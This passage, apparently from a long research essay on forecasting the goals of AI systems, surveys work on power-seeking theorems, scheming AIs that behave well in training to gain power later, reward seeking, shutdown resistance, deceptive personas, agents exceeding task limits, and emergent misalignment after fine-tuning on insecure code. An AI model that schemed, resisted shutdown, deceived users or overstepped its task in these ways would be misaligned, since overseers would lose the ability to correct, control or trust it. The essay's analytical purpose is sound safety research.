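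Suppose a programming task has one test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and a model passes in 2 attempts out of 10. Its average squared distance from a perfect score is 0.8. The average score of 0.2 falls 0.8 short, so bias accounts for 0.8² = 0.64 of this error and variance for the other 0.16. Error-incoherence is the share of the error due to variance, which here is 0.16/0.8 = 0.2. If a better model passes in 8 attempts out of 10, the error falls to 0.2 but the variance is still 0.16, so error-incoherence rises to 0.8. A model can therefore become more reliable overall while its remaining errors become less consistent.

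Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, software problems and questions about AI safety. On every task, the models' errors were less consistent on questions where they reasoned longer or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question, splitting them into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but the errors in the longer attempts were much less consistent.

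The effect of model size was mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion weights, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

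Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This conflicts less with Soares's view than it seems to, because he was writing about what success requires and they measured failures. A strong chess player's rare losses may come from all sorts of slips even though she plays to win every game. Engineers can also remove some of the inconsistency. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias did not change. An agent in the real world often can't undo an action and try again, so averaging would not work there, but other methods of correcting errors might.

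The bigger limitation is that these tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers did not think the models' training had meaningfully rewarded anything else. They write that when developers train for the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as other errors shrink, which is the case pessimists worry about. The measurements are evidence against the idea that a hidden goal lies behind every failure of a current model, but they provide little evidence about what happens when training favours a wrong goal. All of the models date from 2025.

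### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Critics of Soares's post wanted predictions that could prove him wrong, but nobody in the discussion could say how to measure whether a system was behaving like an agent or like a tool. One difficulty is that any behaviour maximises something, so even a stone lying in a field perfectly achieves the goal of lying there.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure that avoids this. They followed the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system if doing so helps us predict it. The measure starts with a candidate goal, expressed as a utility function *U* that gives each outcome a number. It then supposes that the system chooses action *a* with probability

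*P*(*a*) = exp(β*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*a′*))

where *U*(*a*) is the utility expected from action *a* and the sum covers all the available actions. The number β describes how efficiently the system pursues the goal. At 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best action. The goal-directedness score is how much better this formula predicts the system's behaviour than random guessing does, at whichever β predicts best. Prediction quality here means the average logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the action the system actually took.

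In one example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, and the mouse goes the right way 80 per cent of the time. The best β is ln 2, because the formula then gives the correct direction a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and so would a mouse that always ran away from it, because β can be negative.

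The investigator avoids the problem of the stone by choosing which outcomes count and leaving out the system's own actions, so the score depends on a human choice. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score may be misleadingly low if the investigator doesn't think to measure what the system actually aims at. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that the definition has conceptual and technical problems and that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. An investigator who only wants better predictions can accept some subjectivity, because they can still check whether the predictions were right.

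The score covers only the situations in which someone observed the system, which is a more serious weakness when forecasting what the system will do somewhere new. If the parcel robot made no mistakes in training, it would score the maximum of 0.69 per parcel for the goal of sorting by address, and the same for sorting by colour. The company can use the measure to judge how strongly the robot's behaviour points towards some goal, but not to distinguish between goals that called for the same behaviour in training.

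### Aims that serve almost any other aim

Someone who does not know a system's final goal may still be able to predict some of its intermediate goals. MacDermott and colleagues proved, as a simple case, that if an agent can affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's state, it is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's outcome.

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 made a much broader claim, now called instrumental convergence. They argued that intelligent agents with very different final goals would probably all pursue money, resources and continued existence, because these help with a very wide range of goals. Sceptics replied that this merely projected human ambition onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) investigated whether any of this claim follows from mathematics alone.

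A small example shows how their theorem works. A robot can enter a state called Off, which it can never leave, or go to a junction. From the junction it can move to depot A or depot B and stay there. It maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the place where it ends up matters. Give the three final places rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in every possible order:

| Reward at Off | Reward at A | Reward at B | Best place to end up |
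|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | B |

The robot should avoid being switched off in four cases out of six, because it can end up in two places if it keeps running and only one if it does not. The calculation doesn't involve fear or ambition. If the robot could reach *n* places by staying on, and no rewards were tied, the share would be *n*/(*n* + 1).

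The general theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes an agent could reach. Suppose that relabelling the states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, as relabelling Off as A does here, and neither set overlaps with the agent's remaining options. Then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Turner and colleagues also defined a state's power, roughly, as the average reward the best plan would earn from then on, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each place's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2 and the junction has a power of 2/3, because the robot can pick the better of two places from there.

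*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the guaranteed share for one of the original examples from at least half to at least three-quarters. The imbalance may be enormous in larger worlds. The paper suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice.

The main criticism is that the theorem counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although designers don't choose rewards at random. A designer who wants a robot to accept being switched off will look for rewards like those in the first two rows of the table. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to specify good ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem can't show whether this is true, because it concerns how many such reward functions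 exist, not how hard they are to find.

The theory also assumes that the agent acts optimally, fully observes a finite world, and cares about the distant future. An agent that cared only about its next reward, and whose rewards came from the same random distribution everywhere, would be as likely to choose Off as the junction. Real networks are rarely optimal for any reward. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to generalise, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned behaviour in one chapter. But any such extension needs an assumption about which goals training tends to produce, and we can't get that assumption by counting the possibilities.

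"Power" also has a narrow meaning here. A robot that keeps two depots open has more power than one that is shut down, and this makes nobody worse off. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking such power would mean taking it from others, but they conjectured that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

Instrumental convergence is a prediction about motivation, so it conflicts with the claim that nothing about an AI system's motivation is predictable. Pessimists who expect advanced systems to resist shutdown are predicting part of what those systems will pursue. They can consistently hold that a system's final goal is unpredictable but some of the steps towards it are predictable. Researchers can test this prediction by checking whether a system resists shutdown across many unrelated tasks or readily accepts it.

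### What a competent agent must know

Competence puts much firmer limits on an agent's beliefs than on its motivation. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an adaptable agent must have learned a model of how its environment works. This model may be only approximate, but if the agent always chooses perfectly, the model recovered from its choices is exact in almost all environments.

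The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one action to another. Suppose a depot robot decides whether to wrap each parcel against the rain. Wrapping costs 1, and a parcel that gets wet costs 5. An experimenter leaves the yard uncovered on a random fraction *q* of days and tells the robot *q*, but not which days. If it rains with probability *r*, an unwrapped parcel gets wet with probability *qr*, so the robot should wrap when 5*qr* is more than 1. If it starts wrapping when *q* reaches 0.5, then *qr* must be 0.2 at that point, and the experimenter can work out that *r* is 0.4 without looking inside the robot or at the weather.

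The experimenter could only do this because they knew the costs. If wrapping cost 2 instead of 1, the same change of mind would imply that *r* was 0.8. The theorem likewise assumes that the observer already knows the agent's utility function. Richens and Everitt also assumed that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which is true of a forecaster but not of most robots. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removed that assumption.

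Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result about agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. They give an agent either-or goals, such as "reach this state at least so many times or else that one", and see which alternative it goes for. A competent agent chooses the alternative that is more likely to succeed, so its choices reveal how likely it takes each to be. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and *P̂* is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

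|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here *n* is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If *P* is 0.5, an agent that achieves 90 per cent of the best possible success rate on goals with 101 steps must know *P* to within 0.075. On goals with 1,001 steps, it must know *P* to within 0.024. An agent that achieved only 10 per cent of the best possible rate on those longer goals would still have to know *P* to within 0.071.

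Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that they can act perfectly without a world model. The main theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its world and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions and shows that goals with only two parts are enough.

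These theorems support Soares's view that competence over long tasks requires something definite inside a system, but they establish only that it requires knowledge. Richens and colleagues define a general agent as a rule that takes a history and a goal and returns an action, so the goal comes from outside the agent. They describe their result as completing a set of three. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from behaviour and a world model, and their theorem derives the world model from behaviour and a goal.

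Being able to serve many goals does not commit an agent to any one of them. One of Soares's critics made the same distinction between being able to pursue goals and having one. If anything, greater generality makes skill a worse clue to motivation. If a robot can only sort parcels, an observer knows roughly what it will do, but a robot that can run the whole depot might do so for any number of reasons.

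A recovered world model could still help a developer interpret mistakes. If a robot avoids the shortest corridor, the developer can check whether it expected a door along it to be locked. But recovering the model requires assuming that the agent was competently pursuing the goals it was given. If the agent preferred something else, the developer would misread its choices and attribute false beliefs to it.

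### How far variety narrows the field

Optimists also argue that varied training should eliminate wrong goals, because a system that performs well across many different environments can't have a goal that would have made it fail in any of them.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate goals, of which one is intended and 999 are wrong. Each new kind of environment exposes half of the wrong goals that remain, because a system pursuing them would score badly there, and training removes them. After *k* kinds of environment, the expected number of wrong goals left is

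999 × (1/2)^*k*

Ten kinds leave 0.98, or about one, and twenty leave about one in a thousand. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gets its logarithmic result similarly, by choosing environments that rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. The CoinRun experiments with moved coins are also consistent with this.

The calculation depends on the assumption that each environment exposes half of the remaining wrong goals. If each exposed only a tenth, ten kinds of environment would leave about 348 wrong goals, and it would take 66 to get down to one. Similar environments also expose the same wrong goals. If a second parcel depot differs from the first only in the colour of its walls, it will probably eliminate nothing new. The scoring also has to be right. In an environment where the tests reward cheating, a system that wants to do honest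 work scores badly, so training there works against the intended goal.

Some wrong goals, like the parcel robot's untested exceptions, differ from the intended one only in situations that never occur in training. If 20 of the 999 wrong goals are like this, about 21 wrong goals remain after ten kinds of environment, and 20 remain even after a thousand.

A system's own abilities partly determine which situations fall outside its training. Developers can hardly train a system on how it would use a technology it has yet to invent. Soares used birth control as an example, because no record of early human behaviour covered a world in which people had it. One commenter doubted that people's desire for sex without pregnancy had been so well hidden. An Egyptian papyrus from about 1850 BC contains contraceptive recipes, and the commenter thought that careful observers would have noticed people trying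 to separate sex from pregnancy as soon as they understood the connection. If that is typical, a system with a wrong goal will often pursue it in clumsy, small-scale ways before it is capable enough to pursue it fully, and developers who watch for such attempts can act on them.

### Understanding an instruction and acting on it

Modern language models suggest a different reply to the pessimists. Following instructions is itself a competence, which developers train and test like any other, so they may not have to give a machine one fixed goal and get it exactly right, as older arguments assumed they would. Richens and colleagues include instruction following among the goals their theorem covers. A model that is good at it pursues whatever the user asks for, which is how Christiano thought users could control what a system aims at.

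Suppose a system interprets an instruction correctly with probability *u*, and then acts on its interpretation with probability *m*. Leaving aside lucky accidents, it carries out a fraction *u* × *m* of its instructions. If it carries out 98 per cent of them, *u* and *m* must each be at least 0.98. A high score therefore shows that the system both understands people and does what they say, over the range of instructions tested. This range can be very wide, because users keep making requests that no developer thought of.

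Outside the range, the two numbers may diverge. Understanding depends on knowledge of language and the world, and a system needs much of that knowledge to be competent in a new situation, whatever it is trying to do, but it doesn't need the same disposition to obey. A confidence trickster has to understand what his victim wants at least as well as an honest adviser does. The agents that attacked Hugging Face understood the limits of their task and carried on anyway.

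High competence does weaken one older worry, that a machine might do great harm because nobody could explain to it what people meant, since a highly competent system will probably know. But if the scorer always rewarded obedience during training, the training record can't show whether a system does what the instruction says or does whatever will earn a high score. If a user tells both kinds of system to stop when no scorer is watching, the first will stop, while the second will understand the instruction just as well but may treat it as an obstacle.

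## Which goals training favours

If a perfect training record fits many goals, a forecaster needs something besides the record to predict which goal a network will learn. Researchers have tried to predict this from an analogy with evolution, a count of the possible goals, a preference for simple goals, and the characters that language models learn from human writing.

### Evolution and breeding

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares return to Soares's comparison of training with natural selection, which kept whatever genes left the most copies. An observer who knew only this rule could have predicted that humans would become good at finding food, escaping predators and raising children, but would have been unlikely to predict contraception.

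*A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to the book, responds to the objection that plenty of people do want children, so selection got at least part of what it selected for. It points out that sperm banks have to pay their donors and that most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. It also describes a hypothetical treatment that makes a child immune to all illness by replacing the DNA in every cell with different molecules. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that nearly all parents would eventually accept it, although it would end the line of genes that selection had favoured. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave the example of a taste for sweet and fatty food, which helped our ancestors eat well but later led people to invent Oreos.

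As a forecasting method, the analogy rests on one case, and the observer in it knows very little. An observer who also knew that sweetness in the ancestral environment mostly came from ripe fruit could have guessed that humans would evolve a sweet tooth. They would still have struggled to foresee Oreos, but they would have had the motive roughly right. AI developers choose the training environment, so they know far more about it than this observer knew about the ancestral one.

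Christiano had made a similar objection before the book appeared. He thought natural selection was a fairly weak analogy because people can deliberately shape how an AI system trains, and he suggested animal breeding instead. He expected that humans bred to be friendly and accept correction would quite likely do so, at least across the range of behaviour that humans now show. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the programme carefully, he thought the breeding might fail only at abilities far beyond that range.

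A forum essay, *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, develops this reply using dogs. (Gradient descent is the standard method of adjusting a network's weights.) Dogs have less of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves do, and seeing a human face triggers a strong hormonal response in them. The breeds that attack people unprompted are mostly those bred for aggression. The essay doesn't claim that a superintelligent dog would be safe, since it might replace humans with owners who loved it more and played with it more often.

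A member of MIRI's staff answered the breeding analogy with the example of the tiger's bright orange coat. Deer can barely tell orange from green, so selection hid the tiger from them but left it conspicuous to humans. Similarly, he argued, developers select only for what their tests detect, and everything else about the system is free to vary. Even dog breeders, who start from an animal whose basic nature they know, produced pugs that struggle to breathe.

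The tiger example allows limited prediction. Someone who knew what deer can see could have worked out that a tiger's coat was free to be orange, but not that it would be. Likewise, developers who know what their tests miss can say where surprises are possible. Developers also detect far more than deer do and have more control than dog breeders, who could never breed a dog to speak English, because developers can specify billions of examples of the output they want. But neither analogy is enough to predict which goal a network would acquire where nobody was checking.

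### Counting the candidates

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, asked whether an AI system might behave well in training only to gain power later, which he called scheming. One argument that it would is that there are many more possible schemers than non-schemers. A schemer can want almost anything, because good behaviour in training improves its chances of pursuing its own goal afterwards, while a system that behaves well for any other reason needs fairly specific aims. On this argument, training will probably produce a schemer unless something else favours non-schemers.

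Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks don't work. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new inputs, whereas a network that overfits, meaning that it fits its training examples without learning anything that carries over, can do almost anything on new inputs. Far more functions overfit than generalise, so by this reasoning trained networks should be useless outside their training data, but they usually aren't. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to prefer any of them. They argue that once people reject this principle, very little reason remains to worry about scheming.

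What we should expect the parcel robot to do depends heavily on what we count. Suppose ten kinds of parcel never came up in training. A complete rule sends each kind to bay A or bay B, so 2^10 = 1,024 rules fit the training record. One sorts by address, one by colour, and the other 1,022 mix the two. If all the rules are equally likely, the robot will almost certainly follow one of the mixtures.

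We can also count programs instead of rules. Suppose a program is a string of 20 ones and zeros, and sorting by colour takes 8 digits. The robot ignores the other 12, so 2^12 = 4,096 different programs sort by colour. If sorting by address takes 12 digits, because reading is harder than detecting red, only 2^8 = 256 programs do it. Suppose also that each mixture needs all 20 digits, so only one program produces it. Most of the programs that fit the record then sort by colour. But if the robot already contains a reading module, sorting by address might take only 6 digits, and 2^14 = 16,384 programs would do it.

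| What is counted | Sorts by address | Sorts by colour | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Programs, no reading module | 4.8% | 76.2% | 19.0% |
| Programs, with a reading module | 76.2% | 19.0% | 4.8% |

Belrose and Pope's objection succeeds against the count of rules, which implies that the robot has almost no chance of doing anything sensible with new parcels. The objection doesn't apply to the two counts of programs. Both imply that the robot will generalise, but they differ on whether it will do so in the way the company wanted.

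Defenders of the counting argument replied that one should count algorithms, not functions. A critic doubted that there is any objective fact about which algorithm a network runs. Another commenter pointed out that networks avoid overfitting partly because researchers spent years finding techniques that prevent it. Someone who expected overfitting before that work would have been right, and nobody has yet done the same work to prevent scheming.

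Counting programs doesn't show that scheming is likely, either. Suppose the intended goal takes 10 binary digits to write down and 100 other goals take 8 each, but a schemer needs extra digits for reasoning about its training. Each extra digit halves the number of matching programs. If the reasoning takes 5 digits, the schemers outnumber the programs with the intended goal by 12.5 to one. If it takes 10, the programs with the intended goal outnumber the schemers by about 2.6 to one. Nobody knows the real figures, or whether training a network resembles drawing programs at random closely enough for the count to matter.

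*Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* reaches the pessimistic conclusion for a different reason. It argues that a capable system that knows it is in training will seek the highest reward whatever it ultimately wants, because training would otherwise change it. Every goal then earns the same reward, so training favours none of them.

The essay argues that a system may lose the possibly decent goals it had when it was weaker, even if those goals are no longer under pressure, because training will go on rebuilding the machinery that pursues them. The new machinery may take its goals from weights that training never shaped. It cites an effect called grokking, in which a small network first memorises its examples, then abruptly starts applying the general rule, which it had been building gradually since training began. The essay acknowledges that it is unclear how general this effect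 is. A footnote also allows that training may favour goals with short descriptions. "Random" in the title therefore means that developers can't choose the goal, not that all goals are equally likely.

### Simplicity

Counting programs favours simple goals, because a goal that takes fewer digits to specify leaves more of the program's digits free to vary. Networks seem to favour simple functions in roughly this way. Many settings of the weights can compute the same simple function, and small changes to those weights do little harm, so training is more likely to arrive at one of those settings.

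Whether this helps developers depends on what is simple for the particular network. For the CoinRun agent, running right was probably simpler than recognising a coin. In evolution the intended goal was not available, because no genome contains the concept of genetic fitness, which people took thousands of years to think of. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that language models are in a much better position. Claude Opus 4.5 can give an excellent definition of genetic fitness and list the traits that people would want in an improved dog. A model that already understands what its developers want resembles the robot with the reading module, because training only has to connect the concept to the model's choices. But the same model also understands what a test score is, so getting a high score has become a simpler goal too.

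A forecaster would need a measure of simplicity to say in advance which goal is simpler, and Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what it means. Kolmogorov complexity, which Armstrong and Mindermann used, is precisely defined, but no program can compute it in general.

The length of a goal's description in English doesn't reliably predict what a network will learn, either. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) discusses the network that looked for cheese in a maze. "Get the cheese" is the shortest description that fits its training, but the network learned something closer to "go to the top right corner, and if you are already there, get the cheese". After seeing the result, researchers could say that the corner must have been easier to learn. Kokotajlo calls predicting such things beforehand "more an art than a science (if even that)". People may not even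 be able to see what is easy for a network to learn. Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that image classifiers often rely on patterns that are counterintuitive to humans but help predict the right label.

A measure of simplicity would also be of little use if the outcome of training depended on luck. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their book that a powerful AI's preferences might differ each time someone trained it. One critic cites evidence that training is more orderly than this. Draxler and colleagues found in 2018 that a continuous path of networks that all perform well often connects the results of separate training runs. Moschella and colleagues found in 2022 that networks trained on different data can represent what they learn so similarly that one can use another's internal representations without further training. These findings make it less likely that separate runs produce wholly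 unrelated networks. But the copies of BERT started from the same pre-trained network and still varied widely in how much they relied on a shortcut, so runs that are similar by most measures can differ in the rule that matters.

The same critic thinks developers can learn a lot about the simplest function that fits their data by looking at the data. Language models mostly write like the text they learned from, and he thinks they are fairly safe for the same reason the text is. He expects this reassurance to fail once AI systems train other AI systems on machine-written data faster than people can read it.

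### Characters learned from human text

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the idea that a model takes after its data into a theory of what AI assistants are like. They start from pre-training, when a language model learns to predict text. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue this story well, a model has to represent what David wants and what he is likely to do. After training on enough stories, speeches and forum arguments, it can simulate a huge range of characters, or personas.

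Developers then post-train the model, which means training it further on conversations between a user and a character called the Assistant. According to the theory, this mostly teaches the model what sort of character the Assistant is. Formally, *the persona selection model* treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character, which amounts to applying Bayes' rule.

Suppose a model begins with 99 per cent of its probability on a decent programmer and 1 per cent on a malicious one. Its developers train it on a program with a security hole that the user didn't ask for. If a decent programmer would write one once in a thousand times and a malicious one half the time, this example raises the probability of the malicious programmer to 83 per cent. If the user had asked for the hole, perhaps to teach a class on security, both would have written it and the odds would hardly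 change. Real training adjusts weights in small steps, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

The theory explains why a model that learns to cheat on programming tests may start misbehaving elsewhere, and why a prompt that permits the cheating can prevent that wider misbehaviour. It also makes some odd results less surprising. For example, after Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic bird names, it could answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

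This forecast of goals is more specific than any from the analogies or the counts. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, not from alien drives. When they wrote the start of a private thought for Claude Opus 4 about not revealing its secret goal, the model completed it by giving the goal as making paperclips. Its training probably never rewarded that goal, but paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover.

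The theory also has consequences for how developers train models. A developer who wants a model to keep its instructions confidential could train it to deny knowing them or to say that it can't discuss them. Marks and colleagues recommend the second answer, because a false denial would teach the model that the Assistant is the kind of character who lies. They also favour adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data.

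Marks and colleagues accept that behaviour very unlike that of any real or fictional character would count against the theory, but they have explanations for most of the strange things models do. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues compare such cases to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known any better. The line would be evidence that the author wasn't trying to write a believable character only if it had some other purpose, such as sending a coded message.

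That is a fair defence, but then strange behaviour counts against the theory only if someone can show that the model could have played the part better. Human writing also includes swindlers, saboteurs and students who cheat in exams, so almost any misbehaviour will fit some character after the fact. The theory can be proved wrong more readily if someone uses it to predict, before training, which traits a given set of examples will strengthen.

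Marks and colleagues leave open whether a correct theory of the Assistant would also be a complete theory of the model. The possibilities range from a model that has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask to a neutral simulator in which only the simulated characters have goals.

They also describe a possibility between the two. In their example, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The system would then deceive its users even though neither character lies, and an observer who understood both characters perfectly would not have predicted the deception.

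Heavier post-training could make the theory less accurate. Networks have learned chess and Go from play alone, so goal-directed behaviour can develop without human characters to copy. Marks and colleagues expect much more post-training to give language models more opportunity to develop it in the same way. They had not noticed the theory becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this was only an impression.

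### The AI 2027 goals forecast

Kokotajlo's forecast describes how such training might change a character. He leads the AI Futures Project, which in April 2025 published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research. The forecast covers the goals that Agent-3, a fictional system at that stage, would have. In its account, pre-training teaches the model to play many roles, and training on instructions fixes one of them, roughly the one the developers intended. Long training on difficult tasks then distorts that role. The model may at first gather resources because this helps it to be useful. Working out the reason every time takes effort, so training gradually removes the reasoning and leaves a model that gathers resources for their own sake.

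The forecast sets out six hypotheses, with arguments on both sides:

- Agent-3 follows its written specification, because its developers train it against that document. But the graders can't always tell honesty from the appearance of honesty, so training will sometimes reward breaking the rules.
- It does what its developers intended even where the document says otherwise, since it understands them well enough. But hundreds of employees don't all intend the same thing, and their intentions affect training less directly than the document does.
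- It follows an unintended version of either. A system told to act in humanity's interest might stop to ask whether its work does so, but it would then finish fewer tasks. Training therefore favours a system that finds the convenient answer.
- It seeks reward, because a system that cares about anything else will sometimes score lower. But few people are obsessed with whatever reinforces their own behaviour, and it is unclear what such a system would do where no reward was on offer.
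- It pursues proxies. After training on thousands of video games, it might want to push up any score it sees, even a counter that someone had added to the office chat program. But the intended goal also goes with high reward, so it is not obvious why a proxy should win.
- It has some other goal, perhaps one from science fiction or one that it reached by moral reasoning.

Kokotajlo and two colleagues, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, each gave a probability that a hypothesis would "feature prominently" in the true account of Agent-3's goals. They did the same for two ways of combining the hypotheses:

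| Hypothesis | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies and instrumental goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other goals | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Different goals in different circumstances | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Several goals weighed against each other | 40% | 90% | 80% |

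For each forecaster, the first six figures add up to at least 250 per cent. This is valid because several goals can be prominent at once, but it makes the forecast hard to get wrong. The three forecasters agree most closely that Agent-3 will have different goals in different circumstances, which is compatible with nearly everything else in the table. Kokotajlo's figure for reward is ten times Larsen's, although they had the same arguments to consider.

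A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If reward were prominent among Agent-3's goals, Kokotajlo would lose 0.25 points and Larsen 0.90. If it weren't, Kokotajlo would again lose 0.25 and Larsen almost nothing. The score would separate them clearly, but someone would first have to establish what Agent-3's goals were and decide what counts as prominent.

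Readers can compare the group's capability forecasts with what companies have built by a given date and see roughly how wrong they were. Its timelines forecast gave probabilities for when a company would build an AI system that programs better than the best humans, based partly on extending METR's trend in time horizons. The scenario has 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at work, each doing an engineer's job ten times faster than a human. The table of goals has no date of its own and includes no measurement that would settle any of its rows.

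The forecasters acknowledged this uncertainty and wrote that they had to pick something for the story. They made Agent-3's goals a heavily distorted version of its specification, and those of its successor, Agent-4, a set of proxies. They also thought that an AI system's goals might be stable only in situations like those it had trained on. In very strange circumstances, it might remain highly competent but act in ways that depended on accidents of its history. In that case, even someone who knew exactly what Agent-3's goals were at the end of training could not use them to predict what it would do in those circumstances.

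Parts of the forecast could be stated in the same form as predictions about capability. Kokotajlo suggests offering a system a large reward for doing something its specification plainly forbids. A forecaster could choose a date and a set of such offers, then predict what fraction the leading model would accept. The result would show whether the forecaster had correctly predicted the model's behaviour, but not whether the model wanted reward for its own sake.

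## Forecasting a model's dispositions from its training

Agent-3 is fictional, so nobody can check a forecast of its goals, but a forecaster can test predictions about a real model's propensities. The forecaster takes a finished model and a new set of training data, predicts how the model's behaviour will change, then runs the training and compares the result with the prediction. Developers routinely do this kind of further training, called fine-tuning. If nobody can foresee what training does to a system's motivation, these forecasts should do no better than guesses.

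### Emergent misalignment

The best-known surprise of this kind is emergent misalignment, in which one narrow bad habit spreads into wider misbehaviour. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the effect in February 2025 and give the fullest account of it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code for more than 80 per cent of similar requests. But when asked harmless questions unrelated to code, it also sometimes praised Nazi ideology, gave violent advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans.

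The researchers asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world, and used GPT-4o to score each answer for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original never did. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

This change did not appear in models trained on secure code, on complying with harmful requests, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it. Betley and colleagues infer that the intention the examples suggest matters more than the code itself. The persona selection model gives the same explanation.

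That theory came after the result. Intelligibberish's blog post *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) reports that researchers had asked AI safety experts in a pre-registered survey whether training on narrow harmful tasks would cause broader misalignment, and that the experts failed to predict it. The blog post is a second-hand account, and the journal article says only that the first findings surprised even researchers in the field. That surprise is still some evidence against the view that experts can foresee such results by intuition.

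One surprise doesn't show that the effect was unpredictable, though. Once researchers knew about it, they looked for it elsewhere and found it after training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models of 8 billion to 671 billion weights. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o but was far from universal among the open models.

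The rate also depends on how researchers measure it. Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when they asked for answers formatted as Python code, like the training data. Some models that had seemed unaffected also gave misaligned answers in that format. The forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues that the usual scoring overstates the effect. It reports apparent emergent misalignment in a small model fine-tuned on ordinary, harmless data, but when the researchers read the answers, several types that the scoring had counted did not fit the definition. A useful forecast therefore has to specify the model, the data and the test.

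### Reading the data before training

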